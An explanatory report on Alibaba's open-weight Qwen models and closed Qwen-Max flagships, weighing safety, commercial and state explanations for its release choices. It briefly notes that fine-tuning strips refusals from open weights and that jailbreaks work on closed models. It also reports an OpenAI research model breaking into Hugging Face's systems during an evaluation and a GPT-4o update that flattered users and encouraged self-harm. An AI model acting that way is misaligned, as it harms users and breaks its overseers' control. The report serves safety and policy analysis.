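# Alibaba's open Qwen models and closed Qwen-Max flagships: what the division shows about which capabilities are treated as safe to release

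## What Alibaba releases, what it withholds, and why the difference matters

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Its full Chinese name is Tongyi Qianwen, and the first models appeared in 2023. Most are large language models, which read text and produce it by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Others also take in images, video or sound. Alibaba lets anyone download many of the models, but it usually keeps the top tier, named Max, on its own servers and sells access to it.

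Which models Alibaba releases matters to people who worry about the misuse of AI, because Alibaba can monitor and change a model that runs on its own machines but loses nearly all of that control once others have copies. A company might therefore withhold its best model because it fears what the model could do, or it might just want to be paid for it.

### How Qwen models get their names

Alibaba sells access to its hosted models in tiers through a platform called Model Studio. Outside mainland China it now uses the brand QwenCloud, according to LiteLLM's *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)*. Alibaba Cloud's *What is Model Studio* describes Qwen-Max as the best performer, for complex tasks with many steps, Qwen-Plus as a balance of quality, speed and cost, and Qwen-Flash as the fast, cheap option for simple tasks. The model behind a tier name can change, and the tiers rank models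 only within the same generation. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* rated Qwen3.5-Plus equal to the older Qwen3-Max in text performance.

The downloadable models have their sizes in their names, and Qwen's *Key Concepts* explains the naming scheme. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, "Qwen3" is the generation, "235B" means 235 billion total parameters, and "A22B" means that 22 billion are active for each token. Parameters, which most people also call "weights", are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some names also end in a type or a date: "Instruct" for a model that follows instructions, "Thinking" for one that writes out its reasoning first, "Base" for one that has had neither kind of further training, and "2507" for July 2025.

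Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. It has 128 experts and activates 8 per token, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count roughly determines how much computing each token requires. A dense model such as Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters for every token, so one number describes both.

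In August 2026 Alibaba gave one model both kinds of name, Qwen3.8-Max for the version it sells online and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B for the downloadable version. The second name refers to the model's 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, about 4%, are active for any one token.

The word "flagship" is used for both open and closed models, which causes a good deal of confusion. The Qwen team's technical report uses it for Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model. Alibaba Cloud uses it for Max, Plus, Flash and the programming model Qwen-Coder. So "Alibaba's earlier flagships were open" can be true of the largest numbered models but false of Max.

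### Weights, open source and licences

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens of text. The finished weights hold whatever the model has learned, and anyone who has the files can run, study and alter the model without contacting the company that made it.

News stories often call such downloads "open source", but the accurate term is "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to supply the code that prepared the data and trained the model, the resulting parameters, and the training data so far as the law allows. The Initiative's volunteers judged that two research models, Pythia and OLMo, met the standard and that Meta's Llama 2 did not. Qwen releases tend to fall short in the same way. The news article *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*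 lists the specific training data and methods as undisclosed for Qwen3-VL, a downloadable model that also reads images.

A model's licence also governs what users may lawfully do with it. Alibaba released all the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The licence for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is more restrictive. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, a business that sells the model as a service, or builds an AI work assistant on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in any twelve months. Internal use is exempt. The threshold is based on revenue and doesn't take into account how dangerous the use might be.

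*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. The important step for Qwen is from API access to downloadable weights, and Alibaba took it with a more limited version of Qwen3.8-Max. According to Qwen's model card, the open version handles only text and always reasons before it answers. The paid version adds image input, a mode without reasoning, a longer default context and built-in tools.

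### What control survives a release

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. When Alibaba offers a model this way, the weights stay in its data centres. A customer's software sends text over the internet, along with a secret key that identifies the account, and receives text back only if the key is valid. Alibaba Cloud charges the account by the hour and records the number of calls and tokens and the success rate, which the customer can view about an hour after each call.

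According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), this arrangement lets the developer check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce usage rules, and filter inputs and outputs. But a developer may use few of these powers. Counting tokens for billing, for example, does not show that anybody examines the traffic for signs of an attack.

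A developer can also replace a hosted model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If that model had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines. Alibaba can also replace its hosted models. One name it has offered programmers, qwen-max-latest, always points to the newest version in Alibaba Cloud's catalogue.

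Alibaba no longer controls every copy of Qwen3.8-Max. On 27 August 2026, about two weeks after the weights came out, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) published a compressed version, which stores each number less precisely to save memory. An individual account, Rab007, also re-uploaded the weights as *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*. Both copies would remain online if Alibaba deleted its own download page. A hosting site could remove them, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 experts, that would be a significant barrier to many casual users. It would not stop a determined person with a stored copy.

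Anyone with the weights can also alter the model. Alibaba, like other developers, can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues report that people have deliberately done this to thousands of open-weight text models. A developer can release a separate filter with the weights, but users can choose not to run it.

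The most durable protection is therefore to keep dangerous material out of the training data. If a model never learned a subject, fine-tuning has less to bring out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Results vary with the subject and how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering sharply reduced knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and another, on gpt-oss, in which it failed. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly includes pre-release testing for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for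 open-weight models.

The contrast between open and closed releases is not absolute. Users can also get dangerous answers from a closed model through carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. Very large open models are hard to run. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B takes up about 2.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, though a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines. Open weights also bring benefits that an API cannot match. Independent researchers have used the weights of DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, for safety work on a system close to the frontier. Firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and people with small budgets can adapt a model to a neglected language.

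### The pattern and three possible explanations

From 2023 until the summer of 2026, Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but of no Max model. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) describes the Max series up to then as a closed flagship that customers could reach only through an API. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which its model card presents as the first open Max-class model. On 16 November 2026 it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights, though it plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Qwen3.8-Max was the only open Max model and had been out for about three months, so the November launch did not end a tradition of open Max models, as some press coverage suggested.

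Alibaba's decision to keep a model closed does not by itself show that it considers the model's capabilities unsafe to release. A closed model is easier to supervise, since Alibaba can revoke a malicious user's access key, but it is also easier to charge for, since the same key is used for billing, and easier for a government to control.

Alibaba might keep Max closed because it exceeds a safety limit. Some AI developers set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to add safeguards or withhold a model. Alibaba might apply something similar, formally or informally. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that for the model launched in November, Alibaba removed training data aimed at improving its cyberattack skills and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But filtered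 training data is a safeguard that would remain in place if the weights were released, so it cannot by itself explain why Alibaba kept them closed.

A safety limit could also move, because developers and regulators often consider marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. By that standard, a company might release a powerful model openly once a rival has released an equal one, but withhold its next model if that one is more capable than the rival's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that releases can each look acceptable this way and still add up to a large increase in total risk.

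Alibaba may instead treat Max mainly as a commercial product. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, and other cloud companies could sell the same model if the weights were free. The $50 million clause in the Qwen3.8-Max licence is aimed at such businesses. Commercial motives can also explain openness. Lv presents the August release as a change of business strategy, meant to win influence after DeepSeek and other Chinese firms had gained market share with cheap open models. But an explanation that covers both releasing and withholding weights is hard to refute unless it predicts when Alibaba will do each.

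The remaining possibility is that Chinese rules, or informal pressure from officials, might limit what Alibaba can let foreigners download. The division between open and closed models would then reflect the government's judgement more than the company's, and the government's concern could just as easily be rivalry with the United States as danger to the public.

These explanations can overlap, and Alibaba's reasons may have differed between August and November. The main reason matters in practice because Qwen models are among the most capable that anyone can download. In August 2025 a Qwen model ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. If Alibaba is withholding capabilities that it considers dangerous, outsiders can expect it to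 keep withholding them while the danger lasts. If it is protecting revenue, a change in the market could lead it to release the next Max model's weights regardless of what the model can do.

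## What can be inferred when a developer withholds its best model

Outsiders can see which Qwen models Alibaba publishes but not how it decides. To infer the reason for a decision, they need some account of what a company weighs and evidence that would differ depending on the reason.

### The release decision as a comparison

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a laboratory's objective as U = π − χJ. Here π is the profit from a given way of releasing a model, J is the total harm that follows (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory bears itself, for example through lawsuits. Splitting profit into its parts and adding the law gives a simple rule. A company publishes the weights if

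adoption gains + reputation gains > lost sales + expected harm borne by the company + legal cost

where every term is the difference between publishing the weights and only selling access.

Adoption can be worth a lot to Alibaba. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that found more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models by August 2026. Lost sales come from customers who would run a free copy themselves or buy the service from another cloud company. Legal cost covers filings, fines and trouble with officials.

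The harm term includes only the harm that the company itself bears. Commey points out that if the victims are strangers and liability is weak, a company may publish a model that society would prefer it to withhold. It may also withhold a model that society would prefer it to publish, because selling access protects subscription revenue and usage data whether or not it keeps anyone safe. A company's release decisions are therefore a poor guide to what is safe to release, even if it calculates its own interests perfectly.

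The fact that a model is available only through an API doesn't show why the company withheld it. Suppose publishing the model would bring benefits worth 10 and drawbacks worth 11. Lost sales could account for 9 of the 11, with harm and legal trouble adding 1 each. Lost sales could instead account for 3, with either 7 from harm and 1 from legal trouble, or 1 from harm and 7 from legal trouble. The company would keep the model closed in all three cases, though its main reason would be different in each.

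Several reasons can also combine to keep a model closed when none would be enough alone. For example, lost sales might count for 6 against release, harm for 4 and legal costs for 1, with the company willing to publish if either the lost sales or the harm disappeared. In that case, neither can be singled out as the deciding reason.

In practice, the commercial and safety reasons for withholding a model tend to grow together, because the most capable model is usually the one that customers will pay most for and that attackers could do most with. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes an earlier dispute over motives. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry stopped publishing weights. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Other observers noted that the secrecy began just as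 the models became economically useful. Solaiman found a similar pattern across developers up to 2022: language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly released more openly, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Solaiman suggests that powerful models may need more safeguards, but the same pattern would appear if companies withheld them only because they were worth more money.

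### What each explanation predicts

If Alibaba keeps Max closed because it is dangerous, it should withhold any model above roughly the same level of dangerous ability, whatever the model's name or size. Suppose a company withholds a model in January, then in September publishes a smaller one that is just as good at helping people make a virus. Danger was probably not the reason for withholding the first model, unless defences improved in between. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an Alignment Forum post, estimates a high number of expected deaths from openly releasing models with dangerous biological abilities under current defences, but notes that much better screening of DNA orders could reduce the risk.

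The company should also state the limit in advance, since it could tailor a later one to what it has already done, and should base it on tests suited to open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers need to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. It therefore recommends a lower capability threshold for open weights than for an API, so the same model can be acceptable as a paid service but not as a download. Alibaba's decision to keep Max closed is consistent with this reasoning.

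If a developer withholds a model for safety reasons, there should be other evidence of that too. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI cited the risk that attackers could use the model's abilities, and let vetted security partners test it first. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. By contrast, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek each published open models without presenting evaluations comparable to those for a similar model released a few weeks earlier. Alibaba may have tested privately, but outsiders can't check that.

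If a developer withholds its best model for commercial reasons, what it withholds should depend on what its rivals have released. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) compared major models' benchmark scores with whether their developers published them. A model that scored 10 points higher, out of 100, than the best existing open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Habibi's explanation is that a company with a clear lead can make money immediately by selling access, while a company without one gains more from outsiders' improvements. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, other things being equal. Habibi's theory is that they have many products that a better model would improve. Alibaba seems to be in the same position, with its shopping and cloud businesses.

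Habibi's correlation is weaker evidence against a safety motive than it looks. Publishing a model far ahead of every open one would also add the most to what attackers can do, so a similar correlation would appear if companies withheld models out of caution.

A limit set for commercial reasons should also change with the firm's own next product. Xu and colleagues model a developer that supplies a model to an app maker, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Openness makes the app cheaper to build but also makes it easier to switch to the competitor. If the app maker learns little that is specific to the first model, the developer can't keep it as a customer for long, so the developer opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. If the app maker learns more, the developer restricts openness to keep it from leaving. If the app maker learns a great deal, the developer can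 cut the fee and make the model somewhat more open again, because switching would waste so much of the app maker's experience.

In Xu and colleagues' model, openness therefore falls and then rises while the danger of the technology stays the same. They count documentation and tools as openness as well as weights, so their result does not apply directly to the decision about Max. But a company following this logic could reasonably open one generation and close the next, or give away an old flagship once its successor is on sale.

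If the state is limiting releases, Alibaba's behaviour should change soon after a new rule or official warning, and other Chinese developers should change theirs at about the same time, even if they make their money differently. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which Commey describes, apply to services offered to the public and give officials no power to recall copies held abroad. These measures do not by themselves explain why a company would withhold weights, so a state limit would have to come from a different rule or from private pressure by officials. Private pressure is the hardest to test because there may be no public date to compare with the change in releases.

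### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should shift beliefs. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the likelihood (how probable the observation would be if that explanation were true), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The likelihoods in this example are invented to show the method.

| | Safety limit | Commercial limit | State limit |
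|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of withholding the top model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after seeing this | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of opening the largest model days after a rival does | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability after seeing this instead | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Withholding the top model, however many times the company does it, does not help distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict it equally well. Opening the largest model just after a rival does is more informative, since it is five times as likely under a commercial limit as under a safety limit. But someone who first gave the safety explanation an 80% probability and each of the others 10% would still give safety about 53% after seeing it.

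The calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a company might set a safety limit and make purely commercial choices below it. Every release below the limit would then look commercial. The limit would become visible only if the company withheld a model that it had good business reasons to publish, so that is the most useful case to look for.

The result also depends heavily on the likelihood of 0.1, which assumes a fixed safety limit. A company that judges danger relative to what rivals have already published might well follow a rival within days. If that likelihood is 0.4, the probabilities become about 0.36 for safety, 0.45 for commerce and 0.18 for the state, and the observation hardly helps distinguish safety from commerce.

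### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for assessing marginal risk, with closed models, web search and other existing technology as the point of comparison. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences already in place.
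4. Look for evidence that open models make the problem worse.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. It rates the risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person and run them on a phone or laptop. The low rating for hacking applies to the models of early 2024. In July 2026, according to Commey, an internal OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation with reduced safeguards. An open model of similar ability would therefore need a new assessment.

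Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They do not offer their own method as a complete rule for release, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

Later critics focused on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a model with the technology of, say, 2023 and comparing it with a baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. A baseline that keeps moving lets small risks add up unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which accepts that marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to developers comparing a new open release with their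 own previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". This objection matters for Alibaba, whose earlier releases are part of what is already available. A LessWrong post, *Marginal risk is BS*, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people, and that normalizing it gets in the way of an agreement not to build such systems.

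GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A sincere safety policy can therefore change in response to rivals' models, just as a commercial policy does.

There are still ways to tell safety motives from commercial ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But the company promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A company that follows such a policy leaves a public record. We would also expect it to respond to rivals' dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and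 not to their prices or popularity with customers.

Commey adds that marginal risk differs between groups. Suppose a group without access to a model finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so releasing the model adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's example, skilled attackers find substitutes slowly (λ = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (λ = 1.5). If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), release adds 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability after one year but only 0.22 to the defenders'. If the rates were reversed, the defenders would gain more. Amateurs who would never find a substitute get nearly the full benefit in either case.

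Commey also ranked four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best for society in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing in 31.3%, keeping the model under permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Even so, a developer that cares about safety could reasonably publish a powerful model, so publication alone does not show that Alibaba ignored the risk.

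### Staged release and what it can teach

A developer that is unsure how risky a model is can publish weaker versions first. In Solaiman's account of staged release, developers use the time between stages to monitor malicious use and study possible harms. Substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

The best-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI said at the start that it was withholding the larger versions because people might use them for fake news, impersonation or automated abuse. Meanwhile, it monitored online forums and gave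 four research institutions access to study misuse, bias and ways of detecting the model's text.

OpenAI found some talk of misuse, but the people involved showed little technical skill, and it saw no sign that they were carrying out their plans. This evidence was partial, because governments and sophisticated criminal groups don't discuss their work on public forums. Outsiders also replicated the model during those months. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer stop a motivated group, an early form of the marginal-risk argument.

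The length of a delay does not show how much protection it gives. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after it began selling access, which left little time to study misuse. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Even a long delay achieves little if defenders are slow. In another of Commey's examples, defenders with early access put protection in place at a rate of 0.5 per year, while attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 per year. With a one-year head start, a given defender has about an 11% chance of finishing first, and a longer head start barely improves it.

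*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theory of when a developer can learn about risk through frequent small releases, adjusting each one in light of the last. It distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time. A developer needs both because some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a while. The model also assumes that no step can be undone, so going slowly has value because it preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives. A company may still go too fast if it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes much of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the best worst-case result comes from a cap on the speed of scaling that a regulator revises as evidence comes in.

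A developer can learn about risk from small releases only if it can observe how people use each model, leaves enough time for problems to appear, and can stop when they do. Releasing open weights makes that use much harder to observe. Tse and colleagues list indirect methods, such as studying abuse of similar models behind APIs, tracking modified copies on public sites and sharing incident reports, but acknowledge that these do not fully make up for the lost visibility. When many similar models are in circulation, investigators may also be unable to tell which one an attacker used.

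Having enough time to learn from one release before the next is the condition that frequent releases are most likely to break. If misuse takes six months to come to light and a company publishes a new model every six weeks, it will have released four more models before it learns about misuse of the first. Alibaba has often released Qwen models within weeks of each other, which leaves little time for such learning.

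A developer also cannot recall weights once it has published them, though it can still decline to publish the next model. It would learn more by selling access first, studying how customers use and misuse the model, and publishing the weights some months later if it finds nothing alarming. A company that kept its best model behind an API for this reason would release the weights once it had finished monitoring, regardless of what its rivals had done.

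## The release record from 2023 to 2026

Alibaba began testing its Tongyi Qianwen chatbot in April 2023 and opened it to the public that September, after Chinese regulators cleared it. Alibaba had already published the weights of Qwen-7B in August, so anyone could download that model before the chatbot opened to the public.

The table lists Alibaba's main general-purpose language models up to June 2026. It leaves out models made specifically for programming, mathematics, images or sound. A "research" licence forbids commercial use. The "Tongyi Qianwen" and "Qwen" licences are Alibaba's own and allow most commercial use.

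| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | Qwen | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | Open | Research for 1.8B, Tongyi Qianwen for the rest |
| 5 February 2024 | Qwen1.5 | 0.5B to 72B at launch | Open | Alibaba's own licences |
| 6 June 2024 | Qwen2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B, 72B | Open | Tongyi Qianwen for 72B, Apache 2.0 for the rest |
| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Open | Research for 3B, Qwen for 72B, Apache 2.0 for the rest |
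| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 32B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 29 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Not disclosed | Closed | None |
| 5 March 2025 | QwQ-32B | 32B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 28 April 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 21, 25, 30 and 31 July, 6 August 2025 | Qwen3-2507 (updates) | 235B-A22B, 30B-A3B, 4B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 11 September 2025 | Qwen3-Next | 80B-A3B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
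| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | Closed | None |
| 16 and 24 February, 2 March 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 397B-A17B, 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B, 27B, 9B, 4B, 2B, 0.8B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Not disclosed | Closed | None |
| 16 and 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6 | 35B-A3B, 27B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Not disclosed | Closed | None |
| 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Not disclosed | Closed | None |
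| June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Plus | Not disclosed | Closed | None |

Most of the dates for open models come from Qwen's logs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The log and Alibaba's press release both date Qwen3 to 29 April 2025. But TestingCatalog's *Alibaba Cloud debuts 235B-parameter Qwen 3 to challenge US model dominance* (2025) reproduces the team's announcement on X, dated 28 April. Time zones probably explain the difference.

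### How often Alibaba publishes weights

When Alibaba launched Qwen2.5 in September 2024, news reports said it included more than 100 new open models. Alibaba Cloud suggested it might be "the largest opensource release in history". The table lists only seven Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba published each as a base version and an instruction-following version, which makes 14, along with compressed copies and separate families for programming and mathematics. A count of 100 downloadable models is therefore accurate, but it is a poor measure of how often Alibaba had to decide whether a new level of capability was fit to publish.

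If those decisions are counted once per named generation or line, on the day its first weights came out, Alibaba made nine launches between August 2023 and April 2026: Qwen, Qwen1.5, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, QwQ (a line of models that reason before answering), Qwen3, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. That is about three a year. The gaps between launches ranged from 59 to 186 days, with a median of 129 days.

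Another way is to count the days on which Alibaba published weights for at least one new model in the table. There were 16 such days between the launch of Qwen2 in June 2024 and that of Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026, or about eight a year, and the median gap between them was 36 days. The count leaves out 8 August 2025, when Qwen explained how to make some existing models handle inputs of a million tokens but published no new model.

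The gaps between releases varied widely around the median of 36 days. Seven of the 15 lasted eight days or less, because Alibaba often spread one generation over several dates. The longest, from Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.5, lasted 158 days.

If misuse of a model took six months to come to light, Alibaba would usually have launched at least one new generation by then and published weights on about four more dates. The release dates therefore make it unlikely that Alibaba routinely waited to see how people misused one open model before publishing the next. They don't show whether it tested each model thoroughly before publishing it.

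### Small models first, or large ones?

Only the first Qwen generation looks much like a staged release. Alibaba published the 7B model in August 2023, the 14B in September and the 72B in December, but the 1.8B model, the smallest of the four, came out alongside the 72B. Bigger models also take longer to train, so a company that gave no thought to misuse might well have published them in the same order.

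The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists six dense models and two mixture-of-experts models, and Alibaba published all eight on 28 April 2025. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has nearly 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B. Because the models came out together, Alibaba could not have studied how the public used the smallest before deciding whether to publish the largest.

Alibaba then started publishing the largest models first, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-2 from smallest to largest. In 2025 Alibaba updated the 235B model on 21 and 25 July, the 30B model on 30 and 31 July, and the 4B model on 6 August. It followed the same order with Qwen3.5, publishing the 397B model on 16 February 2026 and promising more sizes. It released three models of between 27 and 122 billion parameters on 24 February, and four of 9 billion or fewer on 2 March.

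The way Alibaba trains its small models may explain the order. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), an analysis of the launch, reports that Alibaba put only Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B through its full post-training, which teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. It trained the smaller models largely on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation, so it had to finish the large models first. If Alibaba made Qwen3.5 in a similar way, it may simply have published each batch when it was ready.

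These dates rule out staged release by size within the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 generations, but not from one generation to the next. The largest open model had 72 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 235 billion in Qwen3 and 397 billion in Qwen3.5. A cautious company might increase size in steps like these, but so might a company that publishes whatever it can afford to train. To tell the two apart, we would need to find a step that Alibaba delayed or cancelled because people had misused an earlier model, and the dates alone don't reveal one.

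Alibaba did not publish the base versions of two Qwen3 models, the 32B and the 235B. Other developers use base models to build their own models. Alibaba (2025) announced at launch that all the Qwen3 models were open, and Interconnects at first reported that the base versions were available too. Interconnects corrected this on 4 May, saying that the base versions of the two "largest" models had not been published. It seems to have meant the largest dense model and the largest mixture-of-experts model.

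Competition seems a likelier reason than safety for Alibaba's decision to withhold the base versions of its 32B and 235B models. A base model will attempt some requests that a finished model would refuse, but Alibaba published the finished versions of both models, and users can train the refusals out of those. It also published base versions of the six other models. Interconnects found that the leading open developers' base models scored about the same, and that later training now made most of the difference. A rival that was good at later training could therefore have built a strong competitor on Alibaba's best base model. This is an inference, and Alibaba may have had another reason.

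### Licences and capability

If Alibaba set its licence terms according to how dangerous a model was, the terms should get stricter as models become more capable, or at least not looser. The Qwen2.5 family offers a good test, because Alibaba trained seven sizes in the same generation and published them on one day under three different licences. Qwen reported these scores:

| Model | MMLU, base version | MATH, instruction version | Licence |
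|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.5 | 34.4 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.9 | 55.2 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 | Research |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2 | 75.5 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.7 | 80.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3 | 83.1 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1 | 83.1 | Qwen |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that does badly on both is unlikely to be the more useful one to an attacker, although neither test measures danger directly.

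The 3B model has the strictest licence and the third-lowest scores. Alibaba let businesses use the 7B, 14B and 32B models freely, although all three are clearly more capable. A single capability threshold could not produce these licences, because the restriction applies at 3B but not at 7B.

The 72B model is a more ambiguous case, because it has the highest MMLU score and a special licence. But the instruction version of the 32B model was just as good on several tests, so someone looking for a model to misuse would have lost little by choosing it. The two tied on MATH, and the 32B model was slightly ahead on graduate-level science questions (49.5 to 49.0) and short programming tasks (88.4 to 86.6). The 72B model did better on a harder programming test (55.5 to 51.2).

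The terms of the 72B licence also suggest that Alibaba was concerned about competitors. A business has to ask Alibaba for a separate licence if its product has more than 100 million monthly users, which affects almost only the largest technology companies. A criminal group would fall far below that limit and would probably ignore the licence anyway.

Qwen wrote that it was publishing the 3B model because users wanted that size for mobile applications, and that they wanted models of 10 to 30 billion parameters for production. Alibaba therefore offered a model for phones under a licence that forbids selling products based on it. It may have restricted the model in the hope that phone makers would try it for free and then pay for permission to use it, but this is a guess.

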